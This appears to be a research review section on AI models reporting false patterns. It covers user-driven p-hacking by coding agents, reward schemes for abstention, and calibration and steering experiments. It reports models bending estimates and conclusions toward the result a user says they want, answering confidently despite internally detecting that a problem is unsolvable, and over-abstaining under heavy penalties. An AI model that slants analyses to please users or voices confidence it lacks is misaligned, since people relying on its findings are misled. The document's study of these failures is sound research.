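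### Asking for a particular result

P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. AI agents make this easy, but they may not need a long search to reach the desired conclusion. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told agents to choose, from several defensible approaches, the result that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's regressions gave much the same results as without this instruction, but it more readily concluded that they supported the hypothesis. Codex barely changed. Counting Claude Code's analyses would therefore have missed most of the problem.

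In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether better models are less influenced by the result a user wants. They gave 14 models simulated hospital prices from before and after a merger. Prices rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and didn't change in the other three. In some prompts they asked the model to determine the effect, and in others they wrote "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or the opposite. The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt tended to change their estimates most when asked to show that prices hadn't risen.

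Part of this trade-off may come from how Allen and Peterson measured it. They divided the change in each department's estimate by the neutral estimate and averaged over all six departments. In the three departments with no effect, an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero, so even a drop from 0.1% to 0 counts as a 100% change. But Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 also sharply reduced their overall estimates, and those reductions don't depend on this calculation.

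The prompts in that comparison pushed models to deny a real effect, so the result is weak evidence about whether they invent false ones. Prompts that pushed the other way tended to inflate the better models' estimates. All the models ran at their default reasoning settings, and newer models differ from older ones in too many ways for the trend to be evidence about reasoning length.

Human researchers can guard against p-hacking by preregistering, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that this works badly when a language model does the analysis, because the model is always available and a researcher can privately try many versions of the analysis, then register the one that worked. It proposes registering the analysis for the next model to be released, which nobody can try in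 advance.

### Comparing effort levels

No study of p-hacking by models appears to have compared reasoning effort levels on data with no real effects. The three closest studies varied the reasoning effort of agents working with data, but they measured task performance, not how often the agents reported false effects.

In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 analysed particle-physics data at four effort levels, with three sessions at each. At low effort, no session scored more than 11% of what an expert analysis achieved. The average was 36% at medium effort, 49% at high and 38% at maximum. Sessions at the default setting alone ranged from 8% to 89%, so the differences among the top three levels could easily be due to chance.

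Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern in *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026). Its average score on 12 tasks rose from 0.27 at low effort to 0.48 at medium and stayed there at high. On one classification task, it scored 0.33 at medium effort and zero in all three high-effort runs. Runs that hit a limit before finishing may have contributed to the uneven results at high effort.

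*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that, across 140 runs, two agents used more tokens and submitted longer code with extra effort, but their performance improved on only some measures. Longer code might contain more analyses of the same data or more checks on a single analysis, and its length doesn't show which. Only more analyses would be expected to increase false positives.

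## Can training teach models to say that there is no pattern?

Prompts can make models more likely to report that there is no pattern. Allowing them to answer "random" did this, and so did the 5% rule for forecasting agents. But a user who doesn't suspect a problem won't write such a prompt, and the 5% rule also made the agents miss many real predictors. Training might do better if it taught models to judge evidence well. It would first have to remove an incentive that ordinary reasoning training creates.

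### What the reward pays for

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "no pattern". A model that has found a rule with a 2% chance of being right can expect a reward of 0.02 for stating it and 0 for answering "no pattern". Stating a rule therefore has the higher expected reward as long as it has any chance of being right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that such rewards select against declining to answer across the whole range of training problems.

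Developers can remove the incentive by charging for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs λ, an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)λ, which is positive only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

*TIAR* (2026) notes that under a common scheme, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. This is the case where the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 1. With λ = 9, the model should answer when it is more than 90% sure.

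In practice, a large penalty for wrong answers can make a model stop answering almost all problems. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model that answered about 70% of school mathematics problems correctly. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems, although it had presumably been over 90% sure of many more.

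*TIAR* instead bases the reward for abstaining on the model's success rate on each question, from +1 if all its attempts fail to −1 if they all succeed. On pure noise every rule fails, so "no pattern" would earn the full reward even if nobody had labelled the data as noise. But the model would earn the same reward for giving up on a real pattern that it hadn't yet learned to find.

### The mix of training problems

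Another option is to include null data in training and give a reward of 1 when the model correctly answers "no pattern". How readily the model then reports patterns should depend on how common patterns were in training.

Suppose the evidence in a new dataset favours noise over a pattern by four to one. If 98% of the training problems had a pattern, a model that has learned this proportion perfectly starts with odds of 49 to 1 in favour of a pattern. The evidence reduces those odds to about 12 to 1, so the model still gives a pattern a 92% chance. If two thirds of the training problems had a pattern, the odds start at 2 to 1 and fall to 1 to 2, which is a 33% chance.

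The table shows how this affects a model with a d′ of 1.5 that always chooses the more probable verdict.

| Training problems with a pattern | Criterion, c | False positives | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −2.59 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 67% | −0.46 | 39% | 89% |
| 50% | 0 | 23% | 77% |
| 10% | +1.46 | 1% | 24% |

The model distinguishes patterns from noise equally well in every row. Adding null problems to its training changes only its criterion for reporting a pattern, unless it also learns something new about the data. No mix of null and patterned problems is right for every use, since a model trained for puzzles, which nearly always have a solution, will report far too many false patterns when searching a large dataset.

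### Abstention after reasoning training

Most of the evidence on how reasoning training affects abstention comes from questions that nobody could answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 of these from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it.

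The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average and did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on. They often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought, then gave a definite final answer.

Both reasoning models had learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The model Tülu 3 offers better evidence because its developers released a version from each stage of training. It abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

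Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off the reasoning of one model, s1.1, at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With longer reasoning, its answers were more accurate, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. A distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results across its effort settings. Part of the fall in abstention may be harmless, since a model interrupted after 512 tokens might decline to answer only because it hasn't finished reasoning.

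Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters abstained before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. They told the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but the training never rewarded that reply. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined to answer 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

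The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined, ordinary training | Declined, with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on answerable problems, ordinary training | Accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
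| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

Shi and colleagues don't report how often the models wrongly declined answerable problems, but a model that answered 88% of them correctly can have declined at most 12%. The same model declined 81% of the unanswerable problems. If declining counts as a hit on an unanswerable problem and a false alarm on an answerable one, its d′ is at least 2. The other two models that learned to abstain have a d′ of at least 1.6. The three models can't simply have learned to decline everything, but the two kinds of problem came from different datasets, so the models may have told them apart by style.

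On harder tests, the limit on how many problems the model could have declined is too loose to be useful. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 23% of the Olympiad problems, so it could have declined up to 77% of them. It also declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, but there was no matching set of answerable ones, so it is unclear whether it had become cautious about factual questions in general.

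Raising the share of unanswerable problems in training to 50% had a clearer drawback. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on answerable problems fell to 45%, from about 55% when training included no unanswerable problems, and it abstained no better than it did at 30%. The researchers also checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and found about 13% mislabeled, so training sometimes rewarded models for declining a problem they could have solved.

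Research from 2026 focuses on what models do after they notice that information is missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they keep reasoning, whereas people in a comparison experiment stopped. It proposes rewarding models for checking efficiently whether a task contains all the necessary information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trains models to judge first whether a question is answerable, and to stop reasoning immediately if it isn't.

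Stopping early would also keep a model from trying rule after rule on noise. But a reader can notice a missing fact before trying to solve a problem, whereas a model usually has to examine a dataset before it can conclude that there is no pattern. A habit of judging before examining the data could make the model dismiss patterns that take some work to find.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model both for abstaining from unanswerable questions and for correctly identifying what is missing, which reduces the reward for refusing every question. Their 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. A similar method for pure noise might reward the answer "no pattern" only if the model also reports a suitable test that found nothing.

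### When a reward only moves the criterion

Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments show how strongly a reward can shift a model's threshold. In one experiment, two small models judged whether Python functions contained a bug. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward, because no set of tests can prove that a program has no bugs. A model that claimed there was a bug earned a reward only if it also supplied an input that made the function fail.

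Here, a bug corresponds to a pattern, so claiming a bug in a correct program is a false positive. The reward ratio in the table is the average reward for claiming a bug in a buggy program, at the model's initial success rate, divided by the reward for answering "correct". d′ and c are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and reward ratio | False positives | Detections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
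| Qwen coder, before training | 20% | 66% | 1.25 | +0.21 |
| Qwen coder, 1.25 | 3% | 39% | 1.60 | +1.08 |
| Qwen coder, 2 | 21% | 74% | 1.45 | +0.08 |
| Qwen coder, 3 | 55% | 93% | 1.35 | −0.80 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, before training | 26% | 65% | 1.03 | +0.13 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 1.25 | 6% | 49% | 1.53 | +0.79 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 2 | 22% | 66% | 1.18 | +0.18 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 | 48% | 87% | 1.18 | −0.54 |

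Both models went from rarely reporting bugs to reporting them in about half of all correct programs, while d′ changed much less. At a ratio of 0.95, they almost stopped reporting bugs. Each row after training comes from a single run, and the runs at 1.25 were still changing when training ended.

Rewarding the models for saying "there is a bug" about buggy programs made them more likely to say it about any program, including correct ones. This happened even though training never rewarded a false claim, since no input can make a correct program fail. Generous rewards for finding real patterns could likewise make a model that searches data more likely to report false ones, even if a perfect checker rejects them all.

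In another task, the models judged whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. Under some rewards, they learned to claim that nearly every conclusion followed. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. After the training, the probe still ranked a conclusion that followed above one that didn't 92% to 99% of the time. The models' activations still contained the information, but their answers no longer reflected it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain.

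If models have this information when they look at noise, a better threshold could keep them from reporting many false patterns without their learning any new skill. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes a way to set that threshold. The model can stop at any point in its reasoning and receive a fixed reward. Developers can raise or lower this reward to control how often the model abstains.

### Teaching hypothesis tests

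A model that doesn't know which statistical test to use needs more than a new threshold. *Fisher-R1* trained agents to choose and run tests, using 8,642 synthetic tasks. Each task combined one of 27 statistical methods with a realistic story, a sample size and an effect that was absent, borderline or medium. A program simulated the data and ran the appropriate test, and the resulting p-value and conclusion became the answer key.

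The agents first learned to imitate 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each one, Claude explored the data, checked assumptions, chose a test and drew a conclusion. The researchers had discarded analyses that reached the wrong conclusion. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the agents attempted each task eight times, and training made them more likely to produce attempts like those that earned more reward than the average of the eight.

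Nine tenths of the reward depended on how close the reported p-value was to the one in the key, and one tenth on whether the conclusion matched. To compare p-values, the researchers converted each to a position on the bell curve, so that 0.05 becomes 1.96, and capped the result at 5. The closeness score was

exp(−|z(reported p) − z(reference p)|)

Suppose the reference p-value is 0.60. An agent that reports 0.55 and no significant effect gets a total reward of about 0.94, while one that reports 0.03 and claims an effect gets about 0.17. An agent therefore gets as much reward for correctly reporting no significant effect as for a correct discovery, which removes the usual incentive to claim a pattern. The reward is more lenient near the significance threshold. If the reference p-value is 0.06, an agent that reports 0.04 and wrongly claims significance still gets 0.76.

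The researchers tested the agents on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks with real data from economics, biology and medicine. In each task, an agent receives a hypothesis and a dataset but has to choose the method itself.

| Model | Correct conclusion, easy tasks | Correct conclusion, hard tasks | Conclusion and p-value both right, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
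| Fisher-R1-7B, trained from it | 87.0% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B, trained from it | 87.4% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% | 30.5% |

The 7B model needed both stages. Imitation alone left it at 33.5% on the hard tasks, and reinforcement learning alone brought it to 52.3%.

These gains overstate how much the agents' judgment improved. Guessing between the two possible conclusions would be right about half the time, but the untrained 7B model scored 37.5% because many of its runs produced no usable answer. When each task was run once, operational failures fell from 43.5% of runs before training to 8.5% after. Among the runs that didn't fail, the share with both the conclusion and the p-value right was 52% before training and 54% after. These two groups aren't strictly comparable, since the untrained model probably failed more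 often on difficult tasks, but much of the gain evidently came from completing more runs.

Training also appears to have improved the choice of statistical methods. The wrong method caused 50 failures before training and 29 after, even though far more runs finished after training. In one task about tumours, a few extreme values made a linear regression highly significant. GPT-5.4 detected them but ran the regression anyway, while Fisher-R1 used a rank-based test and found no significant relationship. In one of the synthetic training tasks, by contrast, a rank-based test gave p = 0.018 where a standard comparison of averages gave 0.07. Choosing the right test can remove false patterns and reveal real ones, which should raise d′.

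The published results don't show whether training taught the agents to say that there is no pattern, because neither the main text nor the appendix gives separate false-positive and detection rates. Accuracy could also have risen because the agents shifted towards whichever conclusion was more common in P-Bench.

The answer key is also limited because it records the reference test's result, not whether the simulated effect was real. About 5% of null datasets give a significant result by chance, and for those the key says "reject", meaning that there is an effect. If a third of the training tasks were null, about 144 of them rewarded the agent for reporting a false pattern. This is defensible, since an analyst with only those data would reach the same conclusion, but an agent that matched the key perfectly would still have a false-positive rate of about 5%.

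P-Bench also gives the agent one hypothesis at a time and doesn't test whether it corrects for multiple comparisons. An agent that runs each test correctly could still search through 50 variables and report the best one. Unlike Fisher-R1's training, locking each analysis before revealing new data addresses this problem.

### Learning about causes

Fisher-R1's 27 methods include some for estimating causal effects, such as instrumental variables, which use a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the treatment. But the agent must always conclude that there is or isn't a significant effect, and can't answer that the data are insufficient to determine the cause. *CausalDS* found that the most common causal error among data-analysis agents was claiming to know an effect that the data couldn't determine.

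Corr2Cause, the benchmark about which causal claims follow from a set of correlations, does reward models for rejecting claims that don't follow. But because about 85% of its claims don't follow, a model trained on it could learn to accept a claim only when the evidence favours it by more than about six to one, without getting any better at causal reasoning. Training on equal numbers of valid and invalid claims, and scoring the two separately, would avoid this. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on causal problems makes models more sceptical of suggestive coincidences in stories.

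### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of making the model choose between a pattern and silence, training can reward it for stating how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and being honest about the odds.

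If a rule has a 10% chance of being right, the model's expected reward is −0.63 for stating it with 90% confidence and +0.01 for stating it with 10% confidence. The model still gains slightly by naming the rule, but the reader learns how little to trust it and can ignore every rule below a chosen confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed.

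They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. They also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Both measures are necessary because a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

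| Measure | Ordinary reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, questions like those in training | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Right answer ranked above wrong one, same questions | 50% | 69% |
| Calibration error, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Right answer ranked above wrong one, six other datasets | 50% | 68% |

Chance would give a ranking score of 50%, equivalent to a d′ of zero, and 69% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7. The model's stated confidence therefore became more informative as well as lower. The improvement carried over to other subjects, but the calibration error there was still 0.21, which is a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

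The ordinarily trained model already contained much of this information. Damani and colleagues scored its answers by the probabilities it gave to their words, instead of by its stated confidence. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones 72% of the time on questions like those in training, but only 60% of the time on the other datasets. The confidence reward seems mainly to have taught the model to report what it could already detect, and to do so more reliably on unfamiliar questions.

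How training grades answers matters a lot when the data have no pattern. If training counts any rule that fits the numbers shown as correct, a well-calibrated model will be confident in rules that fit only by chance. Grading rules on fresh data would avoid this. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) bases its reward on entropy, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are, instead of on whether each answer was right. That could fail on noise if entropy reflects how much a model's answers vary, because the models in *CogGym* that kept settling on "odd numbers" would look certain.

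### Changing internal features

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. Mai and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. They compared the features active with and without their reminder to compare proportions or consider alternative explanations. For stories about coincidences, the reminder strengthened features linked to weighing evidence and weakened those linked to plot details.

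The researchers then removed the reminder, selected the ten features that had changed most, and pushed the model's activations in the same direction. This lowered the average rating of the link between events by 8% to 25%.

| Model | Original rating | With reminder | With altered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 5.94 | 4.90 | 4.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.12 | 3.80 | 4.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.14 | 3.44 | 3.80 |

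Llama was the only model for which the intervention had a larger effect than the reminder. The intervention also brought all three models closer to an even split between the larger and the smaller community. For Llama, the smaller community's share rose from 17% to 35%.

The controls leave some doubt about whether those ten features are special. Shifting ten randomly chosen features by as much as the reminder had shifted them lowered Llama's rating to 5.31, over 40% of the full effect. Pushing the selected features in the opposite direction should have made the model see stronger connections, but the rating only rose from 5.94 to 5.98, and many answers became unusable. A completely random push had almost no effect, so the result doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

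The experiment doesn't show whether the models became better at telling coincidences from real connections. The reminder was to avoid overconfidence, and features copied from it might lower every rating equally. DeepSeek's model started close to 4, the "uncertain" point, and the intervention pushed its rating below that. Steering lowered Llama's rating of the coincidences by about 1.5 points, to 4.48, but the steering results don't cover the stories with direct evidence of a link, which Llama rated 6.61 without steering. If steering left that rating unchanged, the model became better at telling the two apart, but if it fell by the same amount, the model only became more reluctant to see any connection.
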